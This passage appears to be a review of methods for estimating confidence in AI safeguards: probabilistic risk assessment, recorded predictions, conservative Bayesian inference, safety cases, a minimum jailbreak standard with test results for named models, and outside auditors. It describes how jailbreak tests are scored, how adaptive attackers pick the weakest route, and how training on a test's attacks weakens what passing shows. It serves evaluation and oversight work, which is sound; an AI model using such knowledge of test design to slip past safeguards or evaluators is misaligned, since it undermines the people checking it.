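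*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns probabilistic risk assessment into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors trace how a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to could each lead to harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

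Bands avoid some false precision, but an assessor can still choose the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues. Good documentation also doesn't establish that an estimate is accurate.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain that the original method doesn't fit AI well because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They compare modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. Jackson and colleagues add that the original method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is hardly possible for a model that people use for almost anything.

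Another difficulty is that the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of estimates. A risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, most current AI risk models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. This assumption is also one of those that would make the ranges too narrow. Researchers also haven't agreed on which model structure suits which kind of AI risk, so results are hard to compare when two teams study the same danger with different structures.

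The method also normally treats the path to an accident as a matter of chance, which is a problem when an attacker chooses the path. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a safeguard, one that works 20% of the time and nine that each work 1% of the time. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 2.9% of the time, but one who knows the best way succeeds 20% of the time. A risk assessment for AI therefore has to estimate how attackers choose, which is one of its least certain inputs.

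### Predictions recorded before a test

The embankment experiment by Hynes and Vanmarcke could expose overconfidence because the engineers had committed to ranges before the clay gave way. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes something similar for AI. A regulator takes a developer's test results and prepares further tests of the same kind, with more varied inputs. The developer receives a detailed description of the new tests but can't run them, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

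A developer who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the model will behave in use. Chan suggests that the regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. The regulator could also compare the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

Yes-or-no predictions are a poor way to judge a safeguard that rarely fails. If 98% of attacks fail, somebody who always predicts failure will be right 98% of the time without knowing anything about the safeguard. Ranges would be more informative. If a developer gives 90% ranges for the attack success rates in 20 independent tests, about 18 of the ranges should contain the result. For a well-calibrated developer, 13 or fewer would contain it only about once in 400 such series, so a result that poor would be strong evidence of overprecision. Regulators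 could detect overestimation of robustness by checking whether most of the results outside the ranges were above them.

The scoring also affects what developers are willing to predict. Chan notes that underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities may be worse than overestimating them, but that developers will exaggerate if regulators penalise only underestimates. He suggests that regulators also judge the reasoning behind the predictions or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

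Chan raises two doubts about his own proposal. A developer who is unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests without predicting anything. And if everyone were equally bad at predicting test results, repeating the exercise for each developer would achieve little. The first doubt seems weaker when the developer is going to run the tests anyway, because recording a forecast beforehand then takes almost no extra effort. The second remains unresolved, since Chan reports no trial. The forecasting tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed shows that people can become well calibrated with training and feedback, but its questions were about world events rather than test results.

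People can also decide in advance what will count as a pass. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, did this for a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program for the part's shape. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same in a more finely divided computer model. Tan's criteria required that evidence, so the result went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. Someone who chose the criteria after seeing the stresses might have found it easier to approve the part. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is to define what counts as a jailbreak before red-teaming begins.

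### Assuming the least favourable belief

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about a safeguard's failure rate, and updates it with test results. But few people can justify a whole distribution. An evaluator might be 70% sure that attackers succeed at most once in 1,000 attempts, but have no idea how high the rate could be if that is wrong.

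Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed *conservative Bayesian inference* for such cases in 2011, with safety-critical software in mind. The evaluator states only beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose that an evaluator believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to know how sure to be that it is at most *b*, a less demanding target. The least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*. If *n* independent attacks then all fail, the evaluator can be at least this confident that the safeguard meets the target:

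θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

The table gives the result if ε is 0.1% and the target *b* is 1%.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | If the evaluator starts 70% sure | If the evaluator starts 40% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 100 | 85% | 62% |
| 300 | 97% | 91% |

The starting belief matters much less after 300 attacks than after 100, so an evaluator who started out somewhat overconfident would do little harm if the test was long enough.

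The method also shows when a test adds no confidence. If the evaluator wants to claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, instead of 1%, the guaranteed confidence stays at 70% however many attacks fail. This is because the stated belief allows the true rate to be just above or just below 0.1%, and no practical test can distinguish the two. To raise the guaranteed confidence, the evaluator would have to defend a further belief, such as how likely the rate is to be far below 0.1%.

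This caution can make a safeguard look much weaker than it is. If just one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the guaranteed confidence in the 1% target falls to zero, because the least favourable prior now puts the 70% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the successful attack has ruled out. An evaluator can avoid this by also stating that no safeguard is perfect, but even with a minimum failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence is still under 5%. Most people would consider one success in 300 attempts fairly good evidence that the rate is not far above 1%.

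Strigini and other researchers later applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars. It should work for a classifier facing ordinary users, whose requests an evaluator can sample at random. It works less well for deliberate attacks, because the formula assumes future attacks will be like the ones in the test.

### Putting a number on a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, and they have since spread to aviation, cars and health care. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. Few of these claims are certain, so people deciding whether to release a system may want to know how confident to be in the conclusion.

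In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if AI made a new kind of attack possible, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more and shut down the system within one more. The argument had seven parts that could be wrong, including the assumptions that connect these steps to the evidence and the conclusion.

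One way to combine the parts is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes they are independent. The other is to add up the doubts about each part and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion whether or not the parts are independent. With either method, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the seven parts were only a small piece of a full safety case.

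The calculation may be too pessimistic. If each of the seven parts has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all seven are true is 65% when the doubts are added and about 70% when the probabilities are multiplied. But if the same circumstances would make all seven true or all seven false, the correct figure is 95%. Correlation therefore strengthens a safety case, which needs every part to be true, although it weakens layered safeguards, which need only one layer to work.

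The calculation can also give a lower figure for more careful work. If a developer divides one claim into five smaller ones and puts 95% confidence in each, because 95% is a natural figure to give, the combined confidence falls to 77%, even though the argument may be clearer and better supported. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose framework Barrett and colleagues used, allow assessors to adjust the result upwards for this reason. The adjustment depends on judgement, so the final number is harder to reproduce.

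Researchers disagree about what such a number means. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 of a forecaster's 20 predictions of sunshine were right, it makes sense to be 95% confident in the next one. But that figure comes from a track record, and AI safety cases have no comparable record. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute probabilities and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems.

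Without a record, the number is more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether to release a model. A developer can see which doubt lowers the total most and investigate it first, even if the total means little. Barrett and colleagues similarly found credible numbers hard to produce but thought that trying to produce them improved the argument.

They also tried to make the inputs more reproducible by having language models simulate the experts. This might help different teams get the same figures, but those figures could still be wrong. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts agreed with each other more than human experts did.

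Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety in fields such as aviation, raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that most AI safety cases are justifications that developers write once a model exists. In aviation, engineers have reason to think an engine is safe because of both the decisions they made throughout its design and its test results. An argument that a company writes afterwards can become what specialists call "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company already wanted to do. A precise probability at the top of such a document could make readers more overconfident.

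### Tests that a safeguard has to pass

In a *proof test*, engineers put more stress on a product than it should meet in use, and remove the weakest examples by rejecting any that fail. With 10% variation, the beam in the earlier example (average strength 15 tonnes, average load 10) had a 0.3% chance of failing. If it first survives a load of 12 tonnes, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The test is informative because a beam that can hold 12 tonnes can also hold 11.

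A beam that holds a heavy load in a proof test should also hold lighter loads of the same kind, but an AI classifier that stops a very sophisticated attack may still miss a simple one that works in another way. Testing can therefore show that a safeguard falls below some minimum, but passing a test provides much less assurance for a safeguard than a proof test does for a beam.

Timm and colleagues designed FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards with this limitation in mind. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Developers can meet it with defences that other companies already use in their products and have described publicly. In the July 2026 tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the standard,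 while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model can pass and may still be insecure.

Failing is strong evidence because the test is fairly easy to pass. It uses only static attacks, and a jailbreak counts only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. The preliminary rounds, which save money, are unlikely to screen out many successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak that the judge would score at 75% has about a 97% chance of getting through the first round, which requires success on at least four of eight requests. The judge is more likely to cause a missed jailbreak, because it misses almost a quarter of genuine successes.

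For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random combinations also worked best on largely the same subjects as the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and subject). A developer can therefore use an inexpensive automatic test to find which subjects need more work, at least if the safeguards are weak. If every attack fails, the test can't show which subjects those are.

A minimum standard can correct a company's belief that its safeguards match the best in the industry. Passing it doesn't establish how confident to be in a safeguard, and the result becomes less informative as developers prepare for the test. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers generate millions of variations on the standard's attacks as training material. This should make the safeguards better against those attacks, but a later pass would then be weaker evidence that they can withstand different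 ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

### Examiners from outside

Investors rely on outside auditors because a company that checks its own accounts has reasons to overlook problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI companies need similar scrutiny. Publishing more information isn't enough because much of the important evidence about safeguards is confidential, so somebody independent has to examine that evidence.

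Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, which matches the best current practice and leaves auditors heavily dependent on what the company tells them, to the highest, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two impossible for now. They also propose rules to protect auditors' independence, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

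Outsiders can find problems that insiders miss. Barrett and colleagues mention external reviewers of a missile defence system who found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed this partly to the team having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Reviewers who want to find flaws are also biased. Barrett and colleagues compare them to prosecutors, whose bias opposes the defence's, and expect the two biases to largely correct each other. This depends on someone weighing both sides fairly. A reader who hears only from the reviewers might think a safeguard is weaker than it is.

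In autumn 2026 two developers gave outside examiners much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would work with access similar to its employees', much as bank examiners work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

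It is too early to tell whether this makes developers' claims about safeguards more accurate. METR, which has close ties to Anthropic, did publicly disagree with the company, concluding that its August risk report understated the acceleration of AI development. But outsiders can't check everything METR saw. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Both documents also concern the pace of research, not how well safeguards resist attack.

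### Attackers who adapt

Methods that work for floods may fail against people, because people can search for the weakest point in a defense. This is a strong objection to conservative Bayesian inference and minimum standards when they rely on static attacks, and to any risk assessment that assigns a fixed probability to an attacker's success.

It is weaker against methods that score predictions, because evaluators can predict what adaptive attackers will achieve. If a new technique defeats safeguards that an evaluator thought were strong, that evaluator's record gets worse, as it should. A record can therefore reflect surprises that happen fairly often, but it is little evidence about one that comes once a decade. Outside examiners have long dealt with adaptive opponents, since people who commit fraud know how auditors work and try to avoid detection.

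### Few recorded failures

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models could do. They add that dangerous models may be only a few generations away, so evaluators may not have time to build a record. Jackson and colleagues similarly report that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on.

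These objections are serious for catastrophes but much less so for safeguards. A developer who tests five subjects on six releases a year could score 30 forecasts, though results for the same release would be partly correlated. None of those tests has to involve any real harm. Most of the practices can do without a history of real failures:

| Practice | What it needs instead |
|---|---|
| Cooke's method | Seed questions from finished tests or simulations |
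| Advance predictions | A test that is about to take place |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A belief that somebody can defend, and representative trials |
| Minimum standards | A collection of attacks and a pass mark |
| Outside examiners | Access to the company's evidence |

Probabilistic risk assessment and numerical confidence in a safety case are harder to use without such a history, because they need a probability for every step or claim. Experts can estimate these probabilities, but the estimates then need checking by one of the other methods. Incident records may not help much in future either. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks made without it will become hard to find for comparison.

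Barnett and Thiergart's own proposal, which needs no record of any kind, is for regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that testers have considered every important route to harm and have got the best performance out of the model. Outside experts would review the list, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified, so this rule could block a system that is in fact safe. But the list alone would show readers what a stated range of uncertainty leaves out.

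### Models that change every few months

A bridge changes little over decades, but a developer may replace a model or retrain a classifier within weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, and continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system. Minimum standards and safety cases need the same stated conditions, automatic withdrawal and monitoring.

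Frequent releases are less of a problem for Cooke's method and advance predictions, because these score the evaluator rather than the model, and each new version provides more forecasts to check. If an evaluator's 90% ranges contained only half of the results for the last six models, the evaluator should use wider ranges for the seventh, even if that model works quite differently. The ranges may have to be wider still if the new model or its attackers differ greatly from the earlier ones, because the evaluator's past record may then overstate their accuracy.
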